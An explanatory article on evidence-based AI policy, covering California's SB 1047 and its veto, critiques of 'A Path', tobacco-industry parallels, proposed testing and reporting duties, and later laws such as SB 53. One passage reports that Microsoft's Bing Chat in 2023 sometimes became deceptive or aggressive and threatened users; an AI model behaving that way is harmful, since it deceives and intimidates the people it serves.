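# Pitfalls of evidence-based AI policy: when demands for proof delay regulation

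## The case for evidence before regulation

Evidence-based AI policy is the view that rules for artificial intelligence, especially costly ones, should rest on scientific evidence about the risks and the remedies. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that if governments set the evidentiary standard (how strong the evidence must be before they act) too high, they will neglect some risks and delay rules that would have given them better evidence.

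Three AI researchers at MIT and at the Mila institute in Montreal published the paper in February 2025. They were responding to a debate in 2024, when members of Congress, academics and investors asked for more evidence before new AI laws. Much of that debate concerned one California bill.

### SB 1047 and its critics

The bill, SB 1047, passed both houses of the state legislature at the end of August 2024. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, wanted to prevent AI catastrophes. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), placed duties on developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, and on anyone who made expensive modifications to such a model. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical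 infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage.

Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build in a way to shut it down, write a safety protocol, and publish a redacted copy of that protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General. Most of this is process regulation, which governs how developers do their work. But the bill would also have limited what they may do, by banning the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

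Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, objected to the bill before the final vote in a letter to Wiener dated 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". Developers had no standard test to determine with confidence whether their models might cause a critical harm, she argued, yet the bill tied liability to guidance that nobody had written. She also thought the bill focused on the wrong risks, because she saw "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models but "ample evidence" of discrimination and misinformation.

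Eight Californian Democrats in the House, including Lofgren, made similar complaints to Governor Gavin Newsom a week later, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). After the legislature amended the bill, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the state Assembly that there was still "simply a lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law. Even so, they favoured some of the provisions that would have produced evidence. They supported the bill's protections for whistleblowers, and they welcomed its new public reporting duties because these would reveal more about frontier systems (the most capable AI systems of their time) and "their true risks".

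The bill's supporters thought it modest. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and pointed out that it created no licensing regime.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Casper and colleagues quote his veto message's demand that any Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". But most of the message criticises the bill for selecting models by their size and cost (Newsom, 2024). Newsom argued that this would burden large models in harmless uses and miss small, specialised ones that might be just as dangerous, which could make the public feel safer than it was. He also wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", so he seems to have objected to the bill's targeting at least as much as to its timing.

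When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he promised an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models. He enlisted Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and other researchers to help, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported. Li had vocally opposed the bill and runs an AI startup, Fortune (2024) noted. Five days before the veto, she and sixteen other academics had published the fullest statement of the evidence-based view.

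### What "A Path" asked for

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, place themselves between people who want strong regulation against extreme risks and people who want none. Their central claim is that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". Taken literally, this claim does not set a high standard of evidence for cheap or easily reversed measures.

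The authors do not say what makes a policy highly committal. SB 1047 combined reporting duties with a ban on some releases, and a legislator could not tell from the document whether the whole bill had to meet the high standard or only the ban. The authors add to the ambiguity in the next sentence by warning against "significant legislation" without a clear understanding of the risks, since that phrase could cover much more.

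The document then sets five priorities:

- to understand AI risks better, from scams and discrimination to biosecurity and extreme risks
- to increase transparency about how developers design and build AI
- to monitor harms after release, as part of an early warning system
- to develop technical defences, both in AI systems and in society
- to build trust in a divided research community

The second and third of these bring the authors closer to their critics than the slogan "evidence first" suggests. They write that transparency requirements for advanced models "would facilitate risk analysis" and that a registry of capable models "might improve transparency". They also want a system of adverse event reporting, which would record how people misuse AI and with what consequences. They hold back on which developers such rules should cover, how much those developers should disclose, and to whom.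 They note that existing laws select models by the amount of computation used in training, and that there is "no solid evidence" behind the thresholds.

The authors end with four milestones for a series of meetings between researchers and policymakers. The first is a taxonomy of risks, and the second is research on how much AI adds to each. A taxonomy of possible policies follows, and then a blueprint that matches policies to circumstances. The blueprint is the most interesting of these. It would say in advance which response fits which development, such as a particular new capability or a demonstrated harm. People who disagree about how likely a large AI-assisted cyberattack is could still agree on what to do if models became able to carry one out. (Several of the authors developed their proposals further in an article in *Science* in 2025.)

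Casper and colleagues find the milestones "extremely easy to agree with" but "unworkably vague". A large database of AI risks already existed when the document came out, they point out, and if that does not count as a taxonomy, it is unclear what would. They also complain that the document gives regulators no particular role in the registry or the incident reports. That seems fair, although "transparency requirements" are hard to imagine without somebody to impose them. (They raise a separate objection about undisclosed industry ties.)

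### Why a government might wait

Early rules can do harm. Critics of SB 1047 argued that if the law holds a model's original developer liable for what others later do with it, the developer may stop releasing models openly, and the small firms and academics who build on open models would lose access to them. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, made this argument to Roll Call while insisting that he wanted AI regulation. The bill's benefits might also have been small. Lofgren and Eshoo observed that a developer in another state could release the same model and Californians could download it. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons.

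These worries are reasonable, but they are forecasts too. The bill never took effect, so nobody knows whether open releases would have stopped. The closest thing to data in Lofgren's letter was Meta's decision not to release some of its models in Europe. Someone who demands strong evidence of a risk before regulating could fairly be asked for equally strong evidence of the regulation's harms.

Rules can also be hard to undo or adjust once they are law. Under SB 1047, for example, a state agency would have revised the compute threshold, the amount of computation above which the law applied, every year from 2027. But the $100 million training-cost threshold was set in the statute and changed only with inflation. If a model trained from scratch for $20 million had turned out to be dangerous, the agency could not have brought it under the law by changing the compute threshold, and the legislature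 would have had to amend the statute.

Then there is the difficulty of estimating the chance of something that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make this argument in the most detail. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who also signed "A Path", and his co-author Sayash Kapoor say that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways:

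- **Past cases.** Car insurers work from the accidents of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction through AI.
- **Theory.** Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can calculate from them how often large ones should occur. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and its governance.
- **Personal judgement.** Here the answers vary wildly. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median among expert forecasters was 0.38%.

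Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that track records can't settle whose estimates of rare risks to trust. In it, one forecaster always knows and reports the true probability of an event. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Such rare events barely affect either forecaster's score. Being 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better would require about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

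Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion concerns legitimacy as well as accuracy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that putting a number on a guess does not make it one. This is a strong objection to costly policies that rest mainly on an estimated probability of AI catastrophe. It has less force against SB 1047, whose text relies on no such estimate and would have required developers to test their own models. The objection also does not show that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to think that forecasters' estimates are too high, such as that people who worry about AI catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting it, but an unreliable estimate can also be too low.

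### Marginal risk, in two versions

The last argument for waiting concerns marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what existing technology already makes possible. If a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner only information he could have found with a search engine, restricting the chatbot protects nobody. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that researchers study every AI risk in this way. SB 1047 had already applied this idea by excluding harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

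Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, defines marginal risk more narrowly in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024). He uses it to mean "a new class of risk" that calls for "a paradigmatic shift in policy", and his example is the arrival of internet worms. If AI made ordinary fraud ten times cheaper, that would be a large marginal risk on the academics' definition, but it may not be one at all on Casado's, because fraud is not new.

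Casado also asks for evidence before a much wider range of policies. He writes that governments should depart from the existing regulatory regime only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Taken literally, this would rule out a new registry or a new duty to report incidents, both of which "A Path" treats favorably. He presents his position as one that leading academics had already proposed, but "A Path" offers marginal risk as a way to study AI, not as a condition for every new rule.

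Casado's evidence that AI is "tremendously safe" includes the mild consequences of models far stronger than GPT-2, which some people once thought too dangerous to release, and the lack of any meaningful effect of deepfakes on the 2024 US election. Those examples describe systems from 2024 and earlier. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias," Casado said at a conference that month, as Fortune (2024) reported.

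His position has changed little since. In a later podcast episode, a16z staff including Casado still want lawmakers to target harmful uses and to leave the development of models alone until its marginal risks are clearer. They also make the practical argument that a law about development has to define AI, and past definitions have become outdated.

Narayanan and Kapoor have moved somewhat further, though not towards bills like SB 1047. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they call for "reducing uncertainty as a first-rate policy goal". They also recommend resilience, or making society better able to withstand harm from any source. According to a review of their work in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, they oppose only overly aggressive safety laws and do not object to laws on present harms such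 as deepfakes.

Their May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, gives more detail about which policies they reject. Stephen Downes, a writer on education and technology who disagrees with them, quotes their criteria. Extraordinary interventions tend to restrict activity because of "anticipated harms rather than realized or demonstrated ones", restrict people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal processes of government. One may dispute these criteria, but a legislator could check a bill against them more easily than against the phrase "highly committal".

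People who agree that policy should follow the evidence can still disagree about what the evidence shows. Lofgren thought there was ample evidence of AI discrimination. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a senior adviser at a Stanford centre on geopolitics and technology, as saying that there "really hasn't been massive evidence" of it.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, a review of research on advanced AI that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments deciding when to regulate AI. According to its latest edition, from February 2026, the dilemma arises because AI systems gain new capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to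 serious harm.

Most of the people who asked for evidence in 2024 accepted that both dangers are real. Newsom did so in his veto message, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede at the start of their essay that "by the time there is concrete evidence, it may be too late". For them the choice depends on how much harm a given rule would do if it proved to be a mistake. But waiting helps only if better evidence turns up in the meantime, and the companies that build frontier systems hold much of the information outsiders would need.

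## The argument that demanding proof causes delay

Casper and colleagues doubt that better evidence will turn up if governments wait. They claim that AI researchers now document some dangers much better than others that may be just as serious. A government that acts only on strong evidence will therefore deal with the well-documented dangers and neglect the rest. The companies that would face regulation gain from this because they avoid the costs of complying for as long as there is no rule, and waiting does not make them share what they know.

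### Six biases in the evidence

AI companies choose what to disclose about their systems. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web-browsing chatbot, and users found that it sometimes became deceptive or aggressive and even threatened them. Nobody was hurt, and Microsoft patched the problems. But it never published a report on them, so other researchers could not learn which technical and organisational choices had led to them. Casper and colleagues write that developers generally published the code and methods behind their best systems before 2020 but have since become much more selective.

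Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can fairly easily catch a language model insulting an ethnic group and train it to stop. But models trained this way still describe different groups with different words and associations, and this subtler bias is harder to detect. Researchers rely heavily on benchmarks, standardised tests for comparing models, but a test simple enough to run on every model is often a poor guide to what happens when the public uses those models. Casper and colleagues cite Ren and colleagues (2024), who found that many benchmarks meant to assess harmlessness mostly tracked a model's general capability.

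The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues write that this success helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth launch. The engineers had evidence of danger but discounted it because nothing had gone wrong yet. A regulator who insisted on a record of actual harm could likewise discount warnings about a kind of disaster that has not happened before.

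White and Asian English-speaking men dominate AI research, and most of them work in a handful of countries. Western researchers who study fairness tend to concentrate on race and gender. India has 22 official languages, a caste system and more religious conflict than Western countries, so a fairness test built around Western categories could easily miss discrimination there.

Casper and colleagues also suspect that researchers' values skew the evidence, and they rely here on *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022). For that study, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues took the 100 most-cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the main sections sentence by sentence and noted which qualities the authors presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96 of the papers and efficiency in 84, while autonomy, justice and respect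 for persons appeared in none. Two papers mentioned possible harms, and only one of those discussed them.

Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose influential papers and left later work to establish whether the pattern holds more widely. Their annotators agreed only moderately on which values a given paper expressed, although they agreed well on whether it discussed harms. A bigger limit for Casper and colleagues' purposes is that the papers are mostly about new methods. A paper that introduces a faster algorithm without discussing its possible misuse provides no evidence about AI risks in either direction. People who study harms often publish elsewhere, including at the conference where Birhane and colleagues presented this work. The study is good evidence of what leading researchers thought worth writing about up to 2019, but weaker evidence that research on risk is too optimistic.

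The last bias comes from industry's involvement in research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023. Casper and colleagues also complain, in the blog version of the paper, about "safety washing", in which companies present research as safety work although it does no more for safety than for anything else.

Academics also have ties to industry. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for links to 14 large technology companies. They could not find enough information to classify many of the professors, and the results change considerably depending on whether those professors are counted.

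| Tie to a large technology company | Professors with the tie | Share of those with known records | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct funding or award | 77 | 52% of 149 | 29% of 267 |
| Any tie, including student funding and past jobs | 125 | 84% of 148 | 47% of 267 |
| Any tie, among those who had published on AI ethics | 32 | 97% of 33 | 65% of 49 |

Casper and colleagues summarise this as a "large majority" of academic computer scientists, which is true only of those with known records at these four universities. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, an article that popularises much of their argument, also gives the 97% without mentioning the unknowns. Abdalla and Abdalla warn that one cannot generalise from four elite universities to all academics. Their definition of a tie is also broad enough to cover a doctoral fellowship or an internship from decades ago. It would include one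 of the authors, who discloses a past internship at Google.

More importantly, they counted ties but did not test whether professors with ties reached different conclusions. They think money biases researchers without anyone intending it, and they base this mainly on studies of other industries.

All six biases, as Casper and colleagues describe them, make AI look safer than it is. Other biases make it look more dangerous, such as the self-selection of worried forecasters that Narayanan and Kapoor described. Researchers who specialise in AI dangers also have reasons to find some. So the list doesn't establish that the evidence as a whole understates the risks. But a weaker claim is enough for the argument. If the strength of the evidence about a risk depends on how easy the risk is to study and who holds the data, as well as on how serious it is, then applying one high evidentiary standard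 to every risk will lead governments to neglect some serious ones.

Waiting would correct some of these biases, since researchers can design better tests and more researchers can come from India. But waiting would do little about disclosure, because a company that has decided not to publish an incident report has no more reason to publish it five years later. Only the company, or somebody with power over it, can change that decision, so the case against waiting is strongest on disclosure.

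### What the tobacco companies knew

Casper and colleagues also argue that industries facing regulation have repeatedly asked for more evidence in order to delay it. Tobacco is the best-documented case.

In 1952 *Reader's Digest* told Americans about studies that linked smoking to lung cancer. Tobacco companies accepted the findings internally, according to Abdalla and Abdalla. But in 1954 they ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to cooperate closely with those who safeguarded public health, and they set up a committee to fund independent research. By 1986 the committee's successor reported spending more than $130 million. Lawyers usually decided which research to fund. They rejected proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking and sought work that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet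 birds.

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General's advisory committee concluded that smoking was a health hazard. That June the Federal Trade Commission ordered a warning on cigarette packets from 1965, with proposed wording that smoking "is dangerous to health" and may cause death from cancer. According to an account in the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, the industry first won a postponement and then persuaded Congress to override the order. Congress required only a statement that smoking "may be hazardous".

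At the Senate hearings in March 1965, Bowman Gray Jr., the chairman of R. J. Reynolds, asked that any warning reflect the "lack of definitive clinical and laboratory scientific evidence", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a collection of industry statements against regulation. The law requiring a label came eleven years after the "Frank Statement", and the label was weak. The companies knew in the 1960s that nicotine was addictive, but the chief executive of Brown & Williamson still denied it to Congress in 1994, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies*.

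S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco (BAT) and sat on its board, explained why the industry behaved this way in a 1976 essay on smoking and causality. Glantz (2026) reprints part of it in *What the BAT chief scientist had to say about causality half a century ago*. Green wrote that legal considerations dominated the companies' public position. They hoped to avoid paying damages to particular smokers by denying that smoking caused disease in general. The industry, he wrote, had "retreated behind impossible demands for 'scientific proof'".

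Casper and colleagues quote a later statement that Green made after splitting with BAT. He called a demand for scientific proof "usually the first reaction of the guilty" and "always a formula for inaction and delay".

Green still thought that evidence mattered. In the 1976 essay, he argued that studies of large groups justified public action on smoking, even though they could not prove that cigarettes had made a particular person ill. His argument implies that the right standard of evidence depends on the decision, which is close to Casper and colleagues' own view. But Green had more than twenty years of data on smokers, and nobody has similar data for an AI-assisted pandemic.

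Casper and colleagues draw on *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, for their account of fossil fuels, acid rain and the ozone layer. They write that in each case industry interests promoted biased science and told the media that there was not enough evidence to act. Exxon's scientists were briefing its managers about carbon dioxide and global warming by the late 1970s. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer was still arguing publicly that the science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Governments did not agree to binding limits on rich countries' emissions until the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never ratified.

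Oreskes and Conway also write that the scientists who first studied warming and the ozone hole predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and that their predictions led people to look for it. Such research would have started too late if governments had funded it only after someone had proved the damage.

### Three quotations and seventeen authors

To show how little the rhetoric has changed, Casper and colleagues print three quotations with the subject blacked out and ask the reader to guess which one is about AI. In the first, a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965 wants no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The second is the one about AI, from the 2024 letter to Newsom in which Lofgren and her colleagues complain of a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". The third is Singer's remark about drastic action.

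The quotations sound alike, but blacking out the subject hides how much evidence there was at the time, which readers need to know to judge them. By 1965 the Surgeon General's committee had reported on smoking. In 2024 no AI model had caused mass casualties, and experts disagreed about whether one would. Lofgren also supported the parts of SB 1047 that would have produced evidence, which someone trying to hide it would be unlikely to do. Casper and colleagues caution readers against "jumping to conclusions from quotes out of context", but their comparison tends to encourage this.

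Their complaint about "A Path" is more specific. The version dated 24 September 2024 lists all seventeen authors under universities and research institutes only. According to Casper and colleagues, five of them also had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. Joelle Pineau was vice president of AI research at Meta. The other four had co-founded companies: Fei-Fei Li World Labs, Percy Liang Together.ai, Ion Stoica Databricks and Anyscale, and Gaël Varoquaux :probabl. In October 2024 the authors added a note that several of them had "unlisted affiliations" and that the document gave their personal views. The note did not name the people or the companies. (Disclosures did accompany the follow-up by Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*.)

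This criticism seems fair. A legislator reading an appeal for caution about regulation would want to know that some of its authors ran companies the regulation might affect. But the ties did not necessarily shape the document. The criticism does not cover twelve of the seventeen authors, and the document was favourable to transparency requirements that some of these companies might have had to meet. Casper and colleagues also thank Bommasani and Dawn Song, another of the seventeen, for helpful discussions, so relations between the two groups were not hostile.

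### How far the comparison holds

Those who ask for better evidence are sometimes right. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin because it had caused bladder tumours in rats. Congress blocked the ban, and later research indicated that the tumours arose through a process that does not occur in humans. People remember tobacco and climate change because the dangers turned out to be real, and a history that included more cases like saccharin would make calls for evidence look better.

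The best reply is that the history does not need to show that AI is dangerous. If a company would ask for more evidence whether or not its product was safe, a legislator cannot infer anything about safety from the request and has to examine the evidence directly. The saccharin case also fits Casper and colleagues' proposals better than one might expect, because Congress required a warning label and ordered more research while delaying the ban.

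A claim does not become false because tobacco companies once said something similar. Casper and colleagues can accept this, since most of their argument does not depend on anyone's motives. For example, Microsoft's missing report leaves the same gap in the evidence whether the people asking for more research are cynical or sincere.

A harder problem for the analogy is that some AI leaders talk openly about the dangers of their products, whereas tobacco companies denied theirs. Hiscott offers a "cynical interpretation" that companies stress the risks to present themselves as the only people able to manage them, and so gain influence over their own regulation. That may be true of some companies, but it is an unsatisfying reply because it counts against them whatever they say. A better reply is that a general warning is not data, since an executive can say that AI might be catastrophic and still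 withhold the test results for the model the company is selling.

Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge other differences. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and it is much harder to trace damage to democracy to an algorithm than to trace a death to smoking. AI's harms are also harder to study because researchers need access to systems that companies protect as trade secrets, whereas a doctor in 1950 could count cancers among smokers without a cigarette company's permission.

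### What companies send to regulators

If AI companies were copying the tobacco industry's research programme, one might expect them to send regulators many favourable studies. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined what commenters cite. They collected 13,698 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten US federal agencies. After they removed duplicates, comments shorter than two pages and some others, 2,664 remained. They extracted the citations with a language model, which found more than 80% of the citations in comments they had annotated by hand.

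Businesses cited sources less than any other kind of organisation did. The table gives the number of citations for each kind of organisation relative to a business comment of the same length.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times | about 8 times |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times | 1.1 times (no clear difference) |
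| Individual | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as the businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which companies write informally and leave the legal argument to their associations.

Businesses cited their own work in about half of their comments, and Tran and colleagues found no significant differences between types of commenter after correcting for multiple comparisons. Of all the self-citations, 55% came from 38 organisations, including universities and civil society groups as well as companies. Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses "most often refer to their own research", but this does not match their figures for research articles, where 40% of universities' citations were to their own work, compared with 16% of businesses'.

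Tran and colleagues see little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. They also think that citing so little evidence "conflicts deeply" with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. The data do not fully support this second conclusion, because the business category is not limited to the companies that made those calls, and a company can describe its own experience or data without citing anything. Tran and colleagues did not examine how commenters used their sources or whether any of them changed a regulator's mind.

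Their results suggest that looking for an equivalent of the tobacco industry's research council is the wrong approach here, because companies do not seem to be overwhelming regulators with studies. The Bing Chat case suggests that a company may instead leave out something important it knows about its system, which a count of citations cannot detect.

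## Fifteen rules for gathering evidence, and how many are now law

If companies hold evidence that outsiders lack, a government can order them to produce it. Casper and colleagues base their proposal on this point. They first distinguish process regulation, such as SB 1047's testing and record-keeping duties, from substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation.

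"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" accepts that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though "not necessarily decisive", reason to postpone substantive regulation. It argues the opposite about process regulation, such as duties to test and report. These duties reduce uncertainty, so they are more useful when a government knows less.

### What a report is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a restriction imposes a loss of 10 on society and prevents a loss of 100 if a suspected danger is real. The restriction is worthwhile if the probability of the danger is above 10%. If the probability is 5%, the expected loss is 5 from waiting and 10 from restricting, so the government should wait.

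Suppose the government could find out the truth first. It would restrict only in the 5% of cases where the danger is real, which lowers the expected cost from 5 to 0.5, so perfect information is worth 4.5. Reports from companies would be less reliable. If they catch half of real dangers and never raise a false alarm, the government pays 10 in 2.5% of cases and loses 100 in another 2.5%. The expected cost is then 2.75, so the reports are worth 2.25. A reporting rule that costs less than 2.25 is worth having, even though the evidence is too weak to justify the restriction.

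Reports have no value, however, if they don't change a decision. They would change nothing if nobody read them or if they arrived after the damage. The same reports would also change nothing if the danger had a probability of 20%. The government would then restrict even without reports, and a report that found nothing would lower the probability only to about 11%, which is still too high to lift the restriction. So uncertainty justifies a reporting rule only if the reports are informative enough to change the government's decision and the government is able to act on them.

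### The fifteen objectives

Casper and colleagues propose fifteen objectives, which they call "risk-agnostic" because none of them assumes in advance which risks are real. Most concern the developers of frontier systems. Grouped by function, with the paper's numbering, they are:

- **A public institution:** a government institute that studies risks, evaluates systems and recommends good practice (1).
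- **Basic facts:** registration of frontier systems with the government, even if the developer never releases them (2), documentation of their intended uses, behaviour and scale (3), and records of the developer's computing resources and where they are (9).
- **Risk assessment:** assessments by the developer (4) and by independent third parties (5), and regular reports on how people use a system after release and with what effects (7).
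- **Precautions:** reports on what the developer does to reduce risks (6), on its security measures (8), and on any procedures for shutting a system down (10).
- **Outside scrutiny:** access to these documents for the authorities, with redacted copies for the public (11), a power for courts to compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors (12), protection and incentives for whistleblowers (14), and prompt reports of serious incidents (15).
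- **Tracing content:** labels, watermarks or metadata on what AI systems produce (13).

Some of these rules require less than they seem to. For example, a developer would have to document which shutdown procedures it has, if any, so a developer with none could comply by saying so. Pressure to adopt a procedure would have to come from whoever read the document.

### The 7D effect

Casper and colleagues call this pressure the 7D effect, after the "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds". A document is discoverable if the other side in a lawsuit can demand to see it. A developer that has to write down the dangers it finds has a reason to fix them, because a court may later read the record and the developer could hardly claim it didn't know about them. If courts could compare its records with its competitors', it would also have a reason to keep up with the most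 careful of them.

Without a duty to keep records, the threat of a lawsuit can discourage companies from documenting dangers. Casper and colleagues quote advice from FindLaw, a legal information website, which warns companies that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw may later help someone sue them. They cite as precedent *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 decision by a California appeal court about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions. The plaintiffs used Ford's own crash tests and cost estimates to argue that it had known about the danger and about cheap ways to reduce it, and the court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages. A company could respond to such a ruling by building safer cars or by writing less down, and a duty to document dangers is meant to prevent the second response.

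The reasoning is plausible, but Casper and colleagues support it with one case and one piece of legal advice. They do not measure how companies behaved before and after such a duty took effect. Lawyers can also make a compulsory report too bland to be of much use to a court.

### Where to draw the line

Most of these rules need a way to identify frontier systems, and legislators have mostly chosen a compute threshold. Casper and colleagues agree with critics that computation is a poor proxy for danger, but they defend thresholds for process regulation because mistakes there do little harm. If a registration rule covers a harmless model, the company fills in some unnecessary forms. A rule that blocked the model's release would need careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that the government could adapt. They also argue that cost and computation may be the only workable proxies until governments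 can evaluate systems well themselves.

The Center for Data Innovation makes the opposing case in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The usual American threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. No model on the market had crossed it at the time, and Grok 3 became the first in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will be above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Developers can also stay below it by deriving a small, capable model from a large one, and newer reasoning models use much of their computation when they answer questions, which a training threshold doesn't count. The think tank wants Congress to have a federal AI centre write and update a definition based on capabilities.

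The forecast of two hundred models is less alarming than it looks, because the American state laws place their heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Several of the models could come from the same company. Models below the threshold are a bigger problem for Casper and colleagues. Their defence covers harmless models that a rule catches by mistake, but developers don't have to report on a dangerous model that the rule misses, so regulators still lack the evidence the rule was meant to provide. Capability thresholds have a drawback too, since somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law requires tests, whereas a developer can estimate a model's computation before training starts.

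### From February 2025 to December 2026

Casper and colleagues checked seven jurisdictions against their list in February 2025. The table counts their verdicts.

| Jurisdiction | Met | Partly met | Partly met by a proposal only | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Brazil | 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
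| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |

Canada, the US and the UK fully met only one objective, creating a government AI institute. No jurisdiction let courts compare developers' documents, and only the EU required reports on systems after release. Casper and colleagues rate Brazil and Canada too generously. They list Brazil's bill as enacted, but only the Senate had passed it, and Canada's bill had lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended.

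The biggest changes since then have come from American states. The next table separates the main laws in force in December 2026 from those passed but not yet in effect.

| Law | Status | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | In force | 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | In force | 1 January 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force | 22 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Not yet in effect | 1 January 2027 |
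| Illinois SB 315 | Not yet in effect | 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 |

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, reduce them and protect unreleased models from theft. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and the results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

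By a rough count, SB 53 meets seven of the fifteen objectives at least in part (3, 4, 6, 8, 11, 14 and 15). It does not require registration, records of computing resources, shutdown procedures or an independent assessment. It is also far from risk-agnostic, because it defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It will therefore produce little evidence about discrimination or fraud. Nor would it have required Microsoft's missing report on Bing Chat, because a chatbot that threatens people without injuring anyone does not meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

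One provision of SB 53 regulates substance as well as process. It lets the state penalise a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, so if the framework rules out releasing a model with certain capabilities, that commitment becomes legally binding. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken it later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

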